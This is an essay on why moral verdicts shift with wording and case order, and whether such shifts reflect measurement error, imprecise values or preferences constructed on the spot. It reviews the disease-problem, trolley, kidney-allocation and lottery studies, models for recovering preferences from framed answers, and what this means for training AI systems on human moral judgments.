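# Moral judgments that still change with wording and order: measurement error, imprecise values, or no settled preference

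## Background: verdicts that depend on how a case is put

People who read a moral case in one wording often judge it differently from people who read it in another, and the case they read just before it can also change their judgment. Psychologists have studied the effects of wording since 1981 and the effects of order since at least the 1990s. Philosophers have argued over whether such shifts make moral intuitions untrustworthy, and researchers who train AI systems on people's moral judgments have to decide how to handle judgments that change in these ways.

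A *verdict* is a judgment on a moral case, such as "permissible" or "wrong", or a choice between two options. A *frame* is a way of describing a case that leaves its stated facts unchanged. An *order effect* is a change in a verdict caused by which cases or options the person saw first. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, counts order as a kind of framing, but notes that psychologists and economists often use "framing" only for wording. The narrower usage is more convenient because an experimenter can vary wording and order separately.

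### The disease problem

The standard example of a frame comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked 152 students to imagine an outbreak of an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs. Program A would save 200 people. Program B offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose A. Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die, and under Program D there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent chose C.

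But A and C are the same program, since if 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die. B and D are also the same. Support for the sure option was 50 percentage points lower when the questionnaire gave the number of deaths instead of the number of survivors.

The two descriptions may not mean the same thing to readers. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss David Mandel's objection that readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, and "400 people will die" to mean *at least* 400. On that reading, the sure option is better in the first version than in the second, so switching makes sense. Their own data count somewhat against this. They gave academics two such scenarios in a row, one in each wording, and the answers to the second were closer to an even split, even though its wording allowed the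 "at least" reading just as much. They concede that there might be some other rational explanation.

### A trolley case after a harsher one

The usual example of an order effect uses the trolley problem. In the Switch case, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a sidetrack where it will kill one. In the Push case, the only way to stop it is to shove a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. Most people accept diverting the boxcar but balk at shoving the hiker.

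Schwitzgebel and Cushman put such cases to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields, in random order. Respondents rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 for "neither good nor bad". Switch averaged 3.2, on the good side of neutral, when it came first. It averaged 4.2, slightly on the bad side, when it followed Push or a variant in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor. Order changed the philosophers' ratings about as much as everyone else's. The same was true of respondents who said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem, and a forced pause for reflection did not reduce the effect.

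Order affects some cases more than others. In the same study, judgments of Push shifted by only 0.3 of a point. *An Experimental Investigation of Emotions and Reasoning in the Trolley Problem*, by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello, found the same pattern. In the figures that Demaree-Cotton tabulates from their experiment, 94 percent called turning the trolley acceptable when that case came first, against 78 percent when it came second, while acceptance of pushing the man barely changed (46 and 48 percent). These experiments therefore show instability in particular cases, and perhaps in particular people, but not in moral judgment generally.

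### How large the effect is

The broadest estimate of the effect of wording comes from the meta-analysis *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021), which pools the results of 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment compared a positive wording (lives saved) with a negative one (lives lost). In experiments that gave each wording to a different group of people, the pooled effect was d = 0.50.

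The statistic *d*, or Cohen's d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average:

d = (average under one wording − average under the other) / standard deviation

Dividing by the spread lets a researcher compare studies that used different scales. By convention, a d of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that about 69 percent of one group score above the other group's average, compared with 50 percent if wording made no difference. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, the order effect on Switch was 0.62, because the average ratings were one point apart and individual ratings typically differed from the mean by about 1.6 points.

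The 0.50 is probably too high. Journals prefer striking results, and small studies with weak effects were missing from the published record. McDonald and colleagues used a procedure called trim-and-fill, which adds hypothetical missing studies (93 of them here) until small studies scatter evenly around the average. That lowered the estimate to d = 0.22, which reduces the bell-curve figure from 69 percent to about 59. The correction assumes that the record is lopsided because some studies went unpublished, so 0.22 is also uncertain, but it is still above zero. The effect also appears outside the disease story. Before the correction, the original problem gave 0.55 and all other scenarios together gave 0.46. The meta-analysis does not cover order effects.

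### Wording and order as nuisance variables

To teach an AI system about moral judgment, researchers commonly show people a series of cases, record their verdicts and fit a model that predicts them. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) calls this "moral preference elicitation" and criticizes most such surveys for asking their questions only once. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) also describes one-time elicitation as the standard approach.

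Researchers in this area normally treat wording and order as *nuisance variables*, which affect the data but aren't what the researcher wants to measure, as clothes affect the reading on a scale. They do so partly because users will describe the same situation in countless ways, and a system whose advice depended on the phrasing would be useless as a guide and easy to manipulate. Demaree-Cotton also observes that someone who judges it wrong to turn the trolley is committed to judging it wrong when a speaker tells the same story in a Scottish accent. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) similarly assumes that judges who apply consistent values to the facts should not be affected by which case comes first, unless they have a duty to follow precedent.

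So the trainer shuffles the order, uses several wordings, and either averages the results or fits a model with a separate term for each influence, roughly:

answer = leaning on the case + effect of wording + effect of order + random noise

The trainer keeps the first term and throws away the rest.

Treating order effects as a nuisance can discard too much. An earlier case sometimes draws attention to a consideration the reader would have missed, which may make the later verdict better informed. The legal study tested this idea against the rival explanation that people simply want to look consistent, in five experiments with 1,023 participants. Some verdicts moved *away* from the verdict on the preceding case, which a wish for consistency cannot easily explain. But deliberate attempts to make the supposedly important information stand out did not produce the same shift. Nobody seems to know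 exactly what causes these effects, and calling them a nuisance is a working assumption.

Suppose the assumption holds and a harsh wording adds exactly one point of badness to everyone's rating on the seven-point scale (the numbers are invented). A woman rates one act 6.5 in the harsh wording and 5.5 in the mild one. If we split the effect evenly between the wordings, her corrected rating is 6, and she thinks the act bad under either wording. She rates another act 4.5 and 3.5. The same correction gives 4, "neither good nor bad", which is an answer she never gave. She said "slightly bad" in the harsh wording and "slightly good" in the mild one.

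The second act illustrates a *remainder*, meaning dependence on frame or order that leaves no stable verdict even after the model has accounted for both. The size of the wording effect is known exactly, but the trainer still has no verdict to use. The disease problem shows the same difficulty in a group. Averaging the two wordings gives 47 percent for the sure option, close to an even split, and it is unclear whether that figure describes what anyone thinks.

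### Three readings of a remainder

On the *error reading*, the woman has a definite view of the second act, or is trying to report a definite moral fact, and her answers reflect that view or fact, the *hidden value*, with noise or bias. Tversky and Kahneman's original analogy suits this reading. They compared frames to viewpoints on a landscape, where a mountain may look taller than its neighbor from one viewpoint and shorter from another, but each has a height. The economist Charles Plott held a related view about preferences in general. As Sugden (2024) summarizes it in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, people have coherent underlying preferences, and their choices come to reflect them with enough practice and incentive. If the error reading is right, better or more measurements should eventually reveal the hidden value.

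On the *imprecision reading*, there is no definite answer to find. The woman has real values that bear on the act, but they do not settle the question, or morality itself does not. An economist would call her preference *incomplete*, meaning that for some pair of options she prefers neither but does not regard them as equally good. More data on such a person would describe the gap in her values more precisely but would not close it. Kahneman came close to saying this about the disease problem in a 2015 e-mail that Sugden prints. He wrote that people who saw that they had answered the two versions differently were "dumbfounded" and felt no pull toward one answer as the truer one, and that "completeness fails". He was reporting informal observations, and he thought that in other problems people often do know which of their conflicting answers is really theirs.

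The *construction reading* goes further. It holds that the woman had no prior preference about the act and made up each answer in response to the question. Its best-known statement is also Kahneman's, from *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). He was discussing an exercise by the economist Thomas Schelling, which Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Helping the Poor Is Not Intuitive* (2012) retells. Schelling's students rejected a larger tax exemption per child for the rich than for the poor. They also rejected charging the childless poor as large a surcharge as the childless rich. These answers conflict, because an exemption for having children and a surcharge for lacking them are the same tax rule described from different starting points. Kahneman concluded that our moral intuitions are about descriptions, and that in both this case and the disease problem there is "no underlying preference that is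 masked or distorted by the frame".

Kahneman's writings supply a good slogan for each of the three readings, all about the same disease problem, which may reflect how hard the readings are to tell apart from people's answers alone. The 2011 remark and the 2015 e-mail are especially close, but the difference matters. People whose values leave a case open still have values that rule some answers out, whereas people with no preference have nothing for a survey to measure until they are asked. *Framing Effects*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, concludes that the evidence does not yet settle whether Kahneman's claim is true of ethical judgments. That seems fair for the evidence from framing experiments taken by itself.

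### Whose values, and whose disagreement

The imprecision reading covers two claims that people often confuse. One is that a person's values do not settle a case, and the other is that morality does not settle it. Philosophers call the second *moral indeterminacy*, meaning that there is no fact about whether the act is right or wrong, rather than a fact we don't know. Either claim can be true without the other. A convinced utilitarian may approve of turning the trolley in every wording and every order, even if there is no fact about whether turning it is right. Someone else may waver for years over a question that has an answer.

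Framing experiments bear much more directly on the first claim than on the second. McDonald and colleagues say that psychology cannot show a moral belief to be justified, but it can show that a way of forming beliefs is unreliable, insofar as it responds to things that both sides of a debate agree are irrelevant. According to a familiar argument, if two frames produce incompatible verdicts, at least one verdict must be wrong. This assumes that the case has a right verdict. If morality leaves the case open, a person whose verdict changes may be incoherent without having missed any fact about which verdict is right.

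Asking each person a question only once doesn't show whether a split in the answers reflects disagreement between people or instability in each person's judgment. If a hundred people split evenly over whether an act is permissible, fifty may firmly believe that it is and fifty that it is not, or all hundred may be wavering and would answer differently tomorrow. In the second case, there may be no settled disagreement.

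Most framing research cannot show which of these possibilities applies to a given person, because each participant sees only one wording. In the disease problem, if the two groups of students were alike and each student had a fixed response to each wording, at least 50 percent would have changed their choice under the other wording. The true share could be as high as 94 percent, since some students might switch in the opposite direction and cancel others out. Demaree-Cotton treats the gap between groups as the chance that a random person's verdict depends on the frame, and gets an average of about 20 percent across the studies she reviews. McDonald and colleagues object, correctly, that this hides differences between people, since the gap is only a minimum. Demaree-Cotton also points out that even a true 20 percent could mean that the frame always affects a fifth of people, or that it affects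 everyone a fifth of the time. Finding out which is true requires questioning the same person repeatedly, as some recent studies have begun to do.

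## Checking that a remainder exists

A remainder concerns one person's judgment of one case, so finding one takes many answers from the same person.

### What a single answer leaves open

A survey that shows each wording to a different group can give the same results whether or not anyone has a remainder. Suppose 80 percent of one group call an act permissible under wording A, and 60 percent of a similar group call it permissible under wording B. Everyone might be alike, with each person saying "permissible" eight times out of ten under A and six times out of ten under B. The wording then affects everyone, but nobody has a remainder, because each person leans toward "permissible" under both wordings. Alternatively, 60 percent of people might always say "permissible", 20 percent might always say "wrong", and the other 20 percent might always say "permissible" under A and "wrong" under B. In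 that case, one person in five has a remainder.

Even a 50-point gap between the groups can arise without anyone reliably switching. The estimate that at least half the students in the disease problem would have switched assumes that each student has a fixed response to each version. If responses were partly random, 44 percent of students might always take the sure option when the story counts survivors and take it half the time when the story counts deaths. The other 56 percent might take it half the time when the story counts survivors and never when it counts deaths. These proportions give the observed 72 and 22 percent, yet nobody in this population usually takes the sure option in one version and usually gambles in the other.

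The same limit applies to the average effect that McDonald and colleagues calculated from comparisons between groups, and to order experiments like Schwitzgebel and Cushman's, in which each participant judges both cases but sees each one in only one position.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that comparisons between groups cannot by themselves show how much framing affects moral judgment. They tested four types of framing effect by showing the same people different frames, and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of *some* moral judgments. Testing the same people more than once is the right kind of design for finding a remainder, but it needs a baseline, because people also change their answers when the wording stays the same.

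### The procedure

A *flip* is a pair of conflicting answers from one person to the same case. The procedure compares how often flips occur when the wording stays the same with how often they occur when it changes.

1. Ask the person about the case several times in the same wording, spread over days and mixed in with other cases. This gives the baseline flip rate.
2. Ask about the same case in other wordings, and after different preceding cases, but keep returning to the original version. If all the A questions came first and all the B questions later, a real change of mind halfway through would look like an effect of wording.
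3. Compare the flip rates, using pairs of answers that are about equally far apart in time.
4. Check whether inattention, misunderstanding or a difference in what the wordings imply could explain the result.

People who recognize a question may repeat their earlier answer without thinking about the case again, and they are more likely to recognize it if the wording is the same. That would lower the baseline rate of changed answers and make wording seem to matter more than it does. Researchers therefore try to disguise the repeats, which causes a different problem in the kidney studies below.

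### Two cases with the same average

Here is an invented example. A man sells the family house, which he promised his dying father he would keep, to pay for his daughter's operation. Wording A opens with the operation and wording B opens with the promise, but they state the same facts. In a separate case, a mother reads her son's diary because she fears that he is being bullied, and this case also comes in two wordings. One respondent judges both cases many times:

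| | Promise case | Diary case |
|---|---|---|
| Says "permissible" under wording A | 90% | 55% |
| Says "permissible" under wording B | 20% | 55% |
| Flips within wording A | 18% | 49.5% |
| Flips within wording B | 32% | 49.5% |
| Flips across wordings | 74% | 49.5% |
| Average "permissible", wordings weighted equally | 55% | 55% |

The flip rates follow from the first two rows if each answer is independent of the others. Write p for the chance that she says "permissible" under a given wording. Two answers in that wording disagree if she says "permissible" and then "wrong", or the reverse, so:

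flips within a wording = 2p(1 − p)

For the promise case under wording A, that is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. With one answer from each wording, the rate is:

flips across wordings = p_A(1 − p_B) + p_B(1 − p_A)

which comes to 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74.

The flip rate across wordings minus the average of the two flip rates within them equals (p_A − p_B)². In the promise case that is 0.74 − 0.25 = 0.49, the square of the 70-point difference. In the diary case it is zero. So if answers flip any more often across wordings than within them, the wording matters.

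But an excess of flips across wordings doesn't establish a remainder. Someone who says "permissible" 95 percent of the time under A and 70 percent under B flips more often across wordings than within them, but she usually says "permissible" under both. Her usual verdict differs between the wordings exactly when her answers flip across them more than half the time. The promise case easily meets this condition.

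If a trainer saw only the average, the two cases would look identical, and a majority rule would label both acts permissible. The label is weakly supported in the diary case but stays the same whichever wording the trainer favors, while in the promise case it depends on how the wordings are weighted. If wording A has weight w in the promise case, the average is 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w), which falls below one half when w is less than about 43 percent. Suppose the trainer weights the wordings by how often people use them, and 60 percent of the people who bring this dilemma to an AI system open with the promise. Then w is 40 percent, the average is 48 percent "permissible", and the label becomes "wrong". The trainer can't tell from the woman's answers which weights are right.

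The diary case has no remainder in the sense used here, since neither wording pulls her one way. She is either close to undecided or reports her view with a lot of noise. Ten answers to each wording would usually be enough to reveal the effect of wording in the promise case. If she said "permissible" nine times under A and twice under B, chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in a hundred. A researcher trying to show that she leans toward "permissible" at all in the diary case would need about 400 answers just to bring the margin of error down to five points, which is more than anyone would sit through.

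The same arithmetic works for order effects. "Asked first" and "asked after a harsher case" take the place of wordings A and B.

### Inattention, misunderstanding and differences in meaning

People who click at random will change their answers about half the time, on easy cases as well as hard ones. The best check on inattention is therefore to repeat some easy cases along with the hard ones. If the same person is steady on the easy cases and unsteady on the hard ones, carelessness is a poor explanation. Response times help too, because careless answers tend to be quick.

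Misunderstanding is harder to exclude, because repeating the question won't reveal it if a person misreads the sentence the same way every time. Someone who reads "200 people will be saved" in the disease problem as "at least 200" may answer each wording consistently and still have a good reason to answer the two differently. A researcher could write "exactly 200", or ask after each version how many people will die and count a changed answer only when the person took both versions to describe the same facts.

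Rewording a question can also change its meaning. *It's not right but it's permitted* points out that researchers ask whether an act is "appropriate", "right" or "permissible", or whether the participant would do it, and treat the answers as interchangeable. The evidence on whether they are interchangeable is mixed. Someone who calls an act permissible but not right hasn't contradicted herself, since many people think morality permits things they wouldn't praise. A test for a remainder should keep the question the same while the description changes, or first establish that the respondent treats the two questions as equivalent.

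Some reversals are more troubling because people are asked for the same judgment in a different format. Across six studies with 719 participants in total, *Moral preference reversals* compared two ways of killing one person to save others. When people rated the actions separately, directly killing one person to save many seemed worse than indirectly killing one to save a few. When people judged the two actions side by side, the ranking reversed, even when the same people gave both kinds of rating. The side-by-side format makes the difference in lives saved easier to notice, so it may inform people better. Even so, a survey should vary the format as well as the wording before anyone calls a verdict stable.

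### How often people flip when nothing changes

The best estimate of the baseline for trolley-style cases comes from Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*. They gave 288 people six dilemmas in which an agent could sacrifice one person to save others, and repeated them six to eight days later. Each person saw the dilemmas in the same order both times, and only the characters' names changed, to make the repeats less recognizable. People answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it".

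On average, 14 percent of people crossed the midpoint of the scale from one week to the next. The average reversal covered 3.6 points, so most were not small shifts around "neither". This figure of 14 percent is the baseline for any study that shows each person two frames a week apart. If 20 percent of people answered the two frames differently, repetition alone could account for most of those differences.

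The rate was highest, at 20 percent, for a case in which the agent flips a switch to send poison gas toward one worker instead of five. It was 10 percent for pushing a large man off a footbridge and 8 percent for a surgeon who kills one patient for organs. The gas case closely resembles the Switch case, where judgments shift a great deal with order, and the footbridge case resembles Push, where they barely shift. Order seems to affect judgments most in the cases where people already waver, although nobody in this experiment saw the dilemmas in more than one order.

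Reversals were also spread across many people. Forty-six percent of people reversed on none of the six dilemmas, a third reversed on exactly one, and about 5 percent reversed on three or more. So it would be a mistake to sort people into stable and unstable groups and discard the unstable one.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of these people back for a third round to test whether they had thought again and changed their minds, since changes made for a reason should last. They generally did not. After a reversal between the first two rounds, the odds of another reversal between the second and third were about five times as high. We would expect this if some people were close to 50-50 on particular dilemmas and their answers kept changing. People who said they had changed their minds through thought or discussion accounted for only about a fifth of the reversals. The third round is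 stronger evidence than these self-reports because, as the researchers concede, people are poor judges of why they change their minds.

Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that judgments about bizarre dilemmas were about as stable as answers to two standard questionnaires about general moral statements. Rehren had expected the dilemma judgments to be less stable.

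### The kidney studies

In two studies, each participant answered the same question far more often. Participants read descriptions of pairs of fictional patients and said which patient should receive the only available kidney.

In the larger experiment in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, participants chose between pairs of patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers 52 people. They gave their own more common answer at least 99 percent of the time on the three pairs chosen to be easy, and 86 to 88 percent of the time on the three controversial pairs. In one controversial pair, the first patient would gain 25 years of life but could work only 10 hours a week, while the second would gain 20 years, could work 30 hours a week and had waited longer. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer on any of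 the six pairs.

The steadiness on easy pairs is good evidence against carelessness. The researchers also dropped any session in which a participant failed an attention check, such as by giving the kidney to someone who would lose years of life from the transplant. Participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2 percent of the time. They seem to have been struggling with close calls. Their unusual answers took longer than their usual ones, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one controversial pair, and their answers were least stable when a model of their other choices gave the two patients similar scores.

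*Moral Change or Noise?* repeated the design with 404 people who completed three to five valid sessions. The six repeated pairs ranged from easy ones, in which seven features favored one patient and one favored the other, to hard ones, in which the features split four against four. On average, people changed 6 to 20 percent of their answers, depending on the pair, with more changes on the harder pairs. Of the 1,410 people who took part, these 404 kept coming back and passed the attention checks, so the rate among everyone recruited may well be higher.

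The 6 to 20 percent is the share of answers that depart from a person's majority answer, so it needs to be converted to a flip rate before it can be compared with the 14 percent from the dilemmas. By the formula above, someone who departs from her majority answer 20 percent of the time will give different answers to a random pair of showings 32 percent of the time. At 6 percent, she will do so 11 percent of the time. The measure also understates inconsistency in people who answered only a few times, because the researcher identifies the majority answer after seeing their answers. Someone who answered six showings by tossing a coin would depart from her majority answer only 34 percent of the time, on average.

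Both studies shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients between left and right so that participants would not recognize the repeated pairs. A participant might have changed her answer because days had passed, because she now read the number of dependents first instead of the years on the waiting list, or for no reason. The published rates combine these possibilities, which is a more serious limit for finding a remainder than the previous one. If a researcher pooled the answers to the promise case in the same way, with half the showings in each wording, 55 percent would be "permissible", the same as for the diary case.

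So the kidney studies establish that many attentive people have no fully steady answer to some life-and-death questions, but they don't establish that the presentation is responsible. Researchers could test that with the same kind of experiment by keeping the layout fixed for half of the repeats, shuffling it for the rest, and mixing the fixed repeats with other pairs to disguise them. If the layout of each showing was recorded, they could also sort the existing answers by layout. A participant who attended all ten sessions saw each repeated pair 20 times, which would give about ten answers with a given patient on the left and ten with that patient on the right.

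## First reading: error around a hidden value

On the error reading, the woman in the promise case has a definite view of the sale, even though she calls it permissible 90 percent of the time under one wording and 20 percent under the other. Something must therefore distort her answers. Psychologists and economists have several models of that distortion, which make different predictions.

### How a definite view could produce changing answers

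The oldest model comes from the study of perception. Gustav Fechner, a nineteenth-century physicist and psychologist, studied how people compare sensations such as the heaviness of two weights, which they confuse more often when the weights are close. In a Fechner model of choice, each option has a fixed value to the person, but she perceives that value with a random error that differs each time. She chooses X over Y when:

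value of X + error on X > value of Y + error on Y

In the 1920s the psychologist L. L. Thurstone applied the same idea to attitudes, with errors that follow a bell curve. The Bradley-Terry model of 1952 uses a slightly different curve, which gives a simple formula:

chance of choosing X = 1 / (1 + e^−(value of X − value of Y))

When two options have equal values, a person has a 50 percent chance of choosing either one. If the values differ by 1, the chance of choosing the higher-valued option is 73 percent, and if they differ by 3, it is 95 percent. For a verdict such as "permissible" or "wrong", the strength of the person's leaning takes the place of the difference in value. Either way, this account implies that people will change their answers often in close cases and rarely in lopsided ones, and the kidney studies fit this prediction.

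In a simpler model, the person always knows what she prefers but occasionally slips, perhaps by pressing the wrong key. Economists call these slips *trembles*. Trembles should be about as common on easy questions as on hard ones, so the kidney studies are evidence that they aren't the whole explanation.

Becker, DeGroot and Marschak proposed a third model, *random preference*, in 1963. In this model, a person has a range of possible states of mind, each with its own complete preferences. Each time she answers, she is in one of these states and accurately reports its preferences. For example, a promise to a dying father matters more to her on some days than on others.

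The Fechner and random-preference models make different predictions when one option is slightly better in some respect and worse in none. Suppose two kidney patients are identical except that one would gain a month more of life than the other. The difference in value is tiny, so a Fechner model predicts that people will choose the wrong patient nearly half the time. A random-preference model predicts that they never will, because in every state of mind they favor the patient who would gain more.

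*Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions* (Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues, 2010) describes an earlier experiment in which 92 people made 45 choices between lotteries twice each. They changed their answers 18.4 percent of the time when neither lottery was plainly better, but they chose a plainly worse lottery less than 1.5 percent of the time. A defender of the Fechner model could reply that people spot plainly worse options and discard them before weighing anything.

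Loomes and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that did not depend on such options. They had 274 students at Spanish universities make each of nine choices six times and price each lottery six times. One lottery offered an 80 percent chance of €22 and otherwise nothing. Another offered an 80 percent chance of €20 and otherwise €8. Both paid €17.60 on average. When the researchers compared each student's prices for the two, the riskier lottery had the higher price 41 percent of the time. If the prices reflect value plus independent error, students should have chosen the riskier lottery about that often, but they chose it less than 3.5 percent of the time.

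Random preference can explain the gap. A bold mood raises the student's prices for both lotteries and a cautious mood lowers them, but in nearly every mood the student dislikes risk enough to prefer the safer lottery. Comparing a price given in a bold mood with one given in a cautious mood makes the choice look much closer than it is.

If random preference is the better model, "error" is a slightly odd word, since the person accurately reports a passing state of mind each time she answers. One could still call her most typical state of mind her hidden value, but it isn't obvious why that state should have more authority than the others.

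Another result is harder to reconcile with a single hidden ranking. The students also stated what chance of winning €120 would be as good as each lottery. For one pair of lotteries, 148 of the 274 students typically gave the riskier lottery the higher price but the safer lottery the higher winning chance, and nobody did the reverse. Random error around one ranking should produce some mistakes in each direction. A few stray answers can't explain the pattern either, because these comparisons use the median of six answers.

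Loomes and colleagues mention one way people could still have consistent underlying preferences. Questions about prices may bring out people's bolder states of mind, and questions about chances of winning may bring out their more cautious ones. The question's format would then bias the answers much as wording does. Loomes and colleagues also warn against discarding a large literature because of one study, and a study of lotteries may not apply to moral cases.

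### Adding a term for the wording

A model can include bias by adding a fixed amount to an option's value whenever the presentation favors it. Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025), in *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, work out what this implies for shoppers who see some products recommended. In one of their examples, which the model doesn't fit, 70 percent of people choose product a when the shop recommends nothing, 45 percent when it recommends only b or only c, and 10 percent when it recommends both. Each recommendation alone draws away 25 percent of people. Under the model, anyone who would choose a under either recommendation alone would also choose it under both, so at least 20 percent should still choose a, but only 10 percent do.

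With two possible verdicts and two wordings, though, the model fits any answers at all. The promise case shows what this means in practice. The calculation uses *log-odds*, the scale on which biases simply add up in a Bradley-Terry model. If p is the chance that she says "permissible", the log-odds are:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Zero is an even split, and positive numbers lean toward "permissible". Her answers come to ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 under wording A, which opens with the operation, and ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 under wording B, which opens with the promise. So:

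2.20 = hidden value + bias of wording A

−1.39 = hidden value + bias of wording B

These are two equations with three unknowns, and the answer depends on what the researcher assumes about the biases:

| Assumption | Hidden value | Chance of "permissible" without bias |
|---|---|---|
| Wording A is unbiased | 2.20 | 90% |
| The wordings bias her equally in opposite directions | 0.41 | 60% |
| Wording B is unbiased | −1.39 | 20% |
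| Both wordings favor "permissible", B by 1 point | −2.39 | 8% |

Every row fits her answers perfectly, and the verdict changes from "permissible" to "wrong" halfway down.

More answers from her would make the estimates of 2.20 and −1.39 more precise, but wouldn't favor any row. A third wording would add an equation, but also another unknown bias. Asking her about a hundred cases in the same two wordings would help show how far apart the two biases are, but not how large either one is. If we add one point to all her hidden values and subtract one point from both biases, the model predicts the same answers. A trainer who uses many wordings and assumes that their biases cancel out is making the assumption in the second row. That may be reasonable, but the data don't favor it over the assumptions in the other rows.

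### Recovering a preference from framed choices

Economists have the same problem with default options. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, imagine an internet company that wants permission to use its customers' data. In their example, 40 percent of customers give permission when they have to opt in, and 65 percent do when they have to opt out to refuse. They propose to rely on the customers who would choose the same way under either policy, and assume that these people choose what they really prefer.

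The company sees each customer under only one policy, but it can work out how many are consistent if it assigns the policies at random and a default never pushes anyone toward the other option. The 40 percent who give permission when they have to opt in would also give it under the opt-out policy. The 35 percent who refuse when they have to opt out would also refuse under the opt-in policy. So 75 percent of customers are consistent, and 40 of those 75, or 53 percent, prefer to give permission.

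The remaining 25 percent follow the default, so their choices don't reveal what they prefer. The share of *all* customers who prefer to give permission could be anywhere from 40 to 65 percent. Applying the 53 percent to everyone assumes that people who follow defaults want the same things as people who don't, and Goldin and Reck expect this assumption to fail in many settings. In data on workplace pensions, they found that employees who were more sensitive to the default were more likely to prefer enrolling.

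The method also fails when the same bias operates in every frame. If both wordings of the promise case describe the daughter vividly and barely mention the father, a consistent answer of "permissible" might come from that shared slant.

Goldin and Reck point out that averaging over wordings pulls the average toward 50 percent, because people whose answers follow the wording split evenly when a survey assigns two wordings at random. In a referendum that needs a supermajority, this could change the outcome.

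Their method relies on the fewest answers where a remainder is largest. If we treat each occasion on which the woman judges the promise case as a separate chooser, the same arithmetic implies that wording makes no difference on 20 + 10 = 30 percent of occasions, and that she says "permissible" on two-thirds of those. On the other 70 percent she follows the wording. It seems strange to let less than a third of her answers settle what she thinks.

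In *Time is Knowledge*, Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) measure how long people take to answer as well as what they answer. People tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger, so slow answers should come mostly from people who are nearly indifferent.

Suppose a clinic makes refusing a vaccine the default for some people and accepting it the default for others. A truly indifferent person goes along with whichever default she gets. Benkert and colleagues assume that the two defaults push her equally hard, so she takes the same time to answer in both cases. Call that time t*. When refusal is the default, people who truly prefer to refuse do so within t*. When acceptance is the default, people who truly prefer to accept do so within t*, and everyone else prefers to refuse. This gives two ways to calculate the same share:

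share who prefer to refuse = share who refuse within t*, when refusal is the default

share who prefer to refuse = 1 − share who accept within t*, when acceptance is the default

As t* gets longer, the first quantity rises and the second falls, so a researcher can find the share at which they meet.

Benkert and colleagues tested the method on an experiment by Serra-Garcia and Szech, who asked about 600 people whether they would get a COVID-19 vaccine. Some people saw "no appointment" as the default, some saw an existing appointment as the default, and some saw no default at all. The last group provides a neutral answer to check the predictions against:

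| | Share who remain unvaccinated |
|---|---|
| Default is no appointment | 34.2% |
| Default is an appointment | 30.3% |
| No default | 33.5% |
| Prediction from response times | 33.8% |
| Prediction from averaging the two defaults | 32.3% |
| Prediction from Goldin and Reck's method | 31.5% |

The response-time prediction is the closest, but this is weak evidence. The two default groups differ by only four points, so none of the methods could have missed by much. With roughly 200 people in each group, chance could easily move the no-default figure by three points. Benkert and colleagues drew 5,000 random resamples from the two default groups, and response times gave the best prediction in 57 percent of them. But they kept the no-default figure fixed at 33.5 percent, so the resampling doesn't account for the uncertainty in that figure.

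For the promise case, the method assumes that both frames push an indifferent person equally hard. This is a weaker version of the assumption in the second row of the log-odds table, because it doesn't require the errors to follow a particular curve. But if wording B is unbiased, the method will give the wrong answer, and the response times may not reveal it. The vaccine experiment had a neutral version to compare with, but the promise story has no neutral order because it has to mention either the promise or the operation first.

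Benkert and colleagues also warn that response times reflect how complex a question is and whether people answer by instinct, as well as how strongly they feel.

Response times may be more useful for the diary case, where wording has no effect. The woman says "permissible" 55 percent of the time, but her average leaning could still be the other way, because a few strong leanings can outweigh many weak ones. Benkert and colleagues describe a test by Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer that addresses this by counting the answers given within one second, two seconds and so on. If "permissible" is ahead at every cutoff, her average leaning is toward "permissible" however the errors are distributed, provided that she answers equally fast when she leans equally strongly in either direction.

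### What behavior alone leaves open

All these methods rely on an assumption about how people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of observation can remove the need for such an assumption. They divide a person into a *reward function*, which records how much she values each act in each situation, and a *planner*, which contains all her biases and turns those values into behavior, the only thing an observer sees.

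Their first theorem is that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function. They prove it with a planner that produces the behavior whatever the reward function is. So even a complete record of what the woman would say under every possible wording is compatible with her valuing anything.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. In one, she has no preferences and just behaves as she does. In another, she wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, so she never makes a mistake. Every sensible explanation also has a mirror image, in which she wants the opposite of what we think she wants and always acts against her own wishes. The mirror image is about as simple as the original, because building it takes only two minus signs. This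 part of the argument is less rigorous than the theorem, because the length of a description depends on the programming language, and they have to assume a "reasonable" one.

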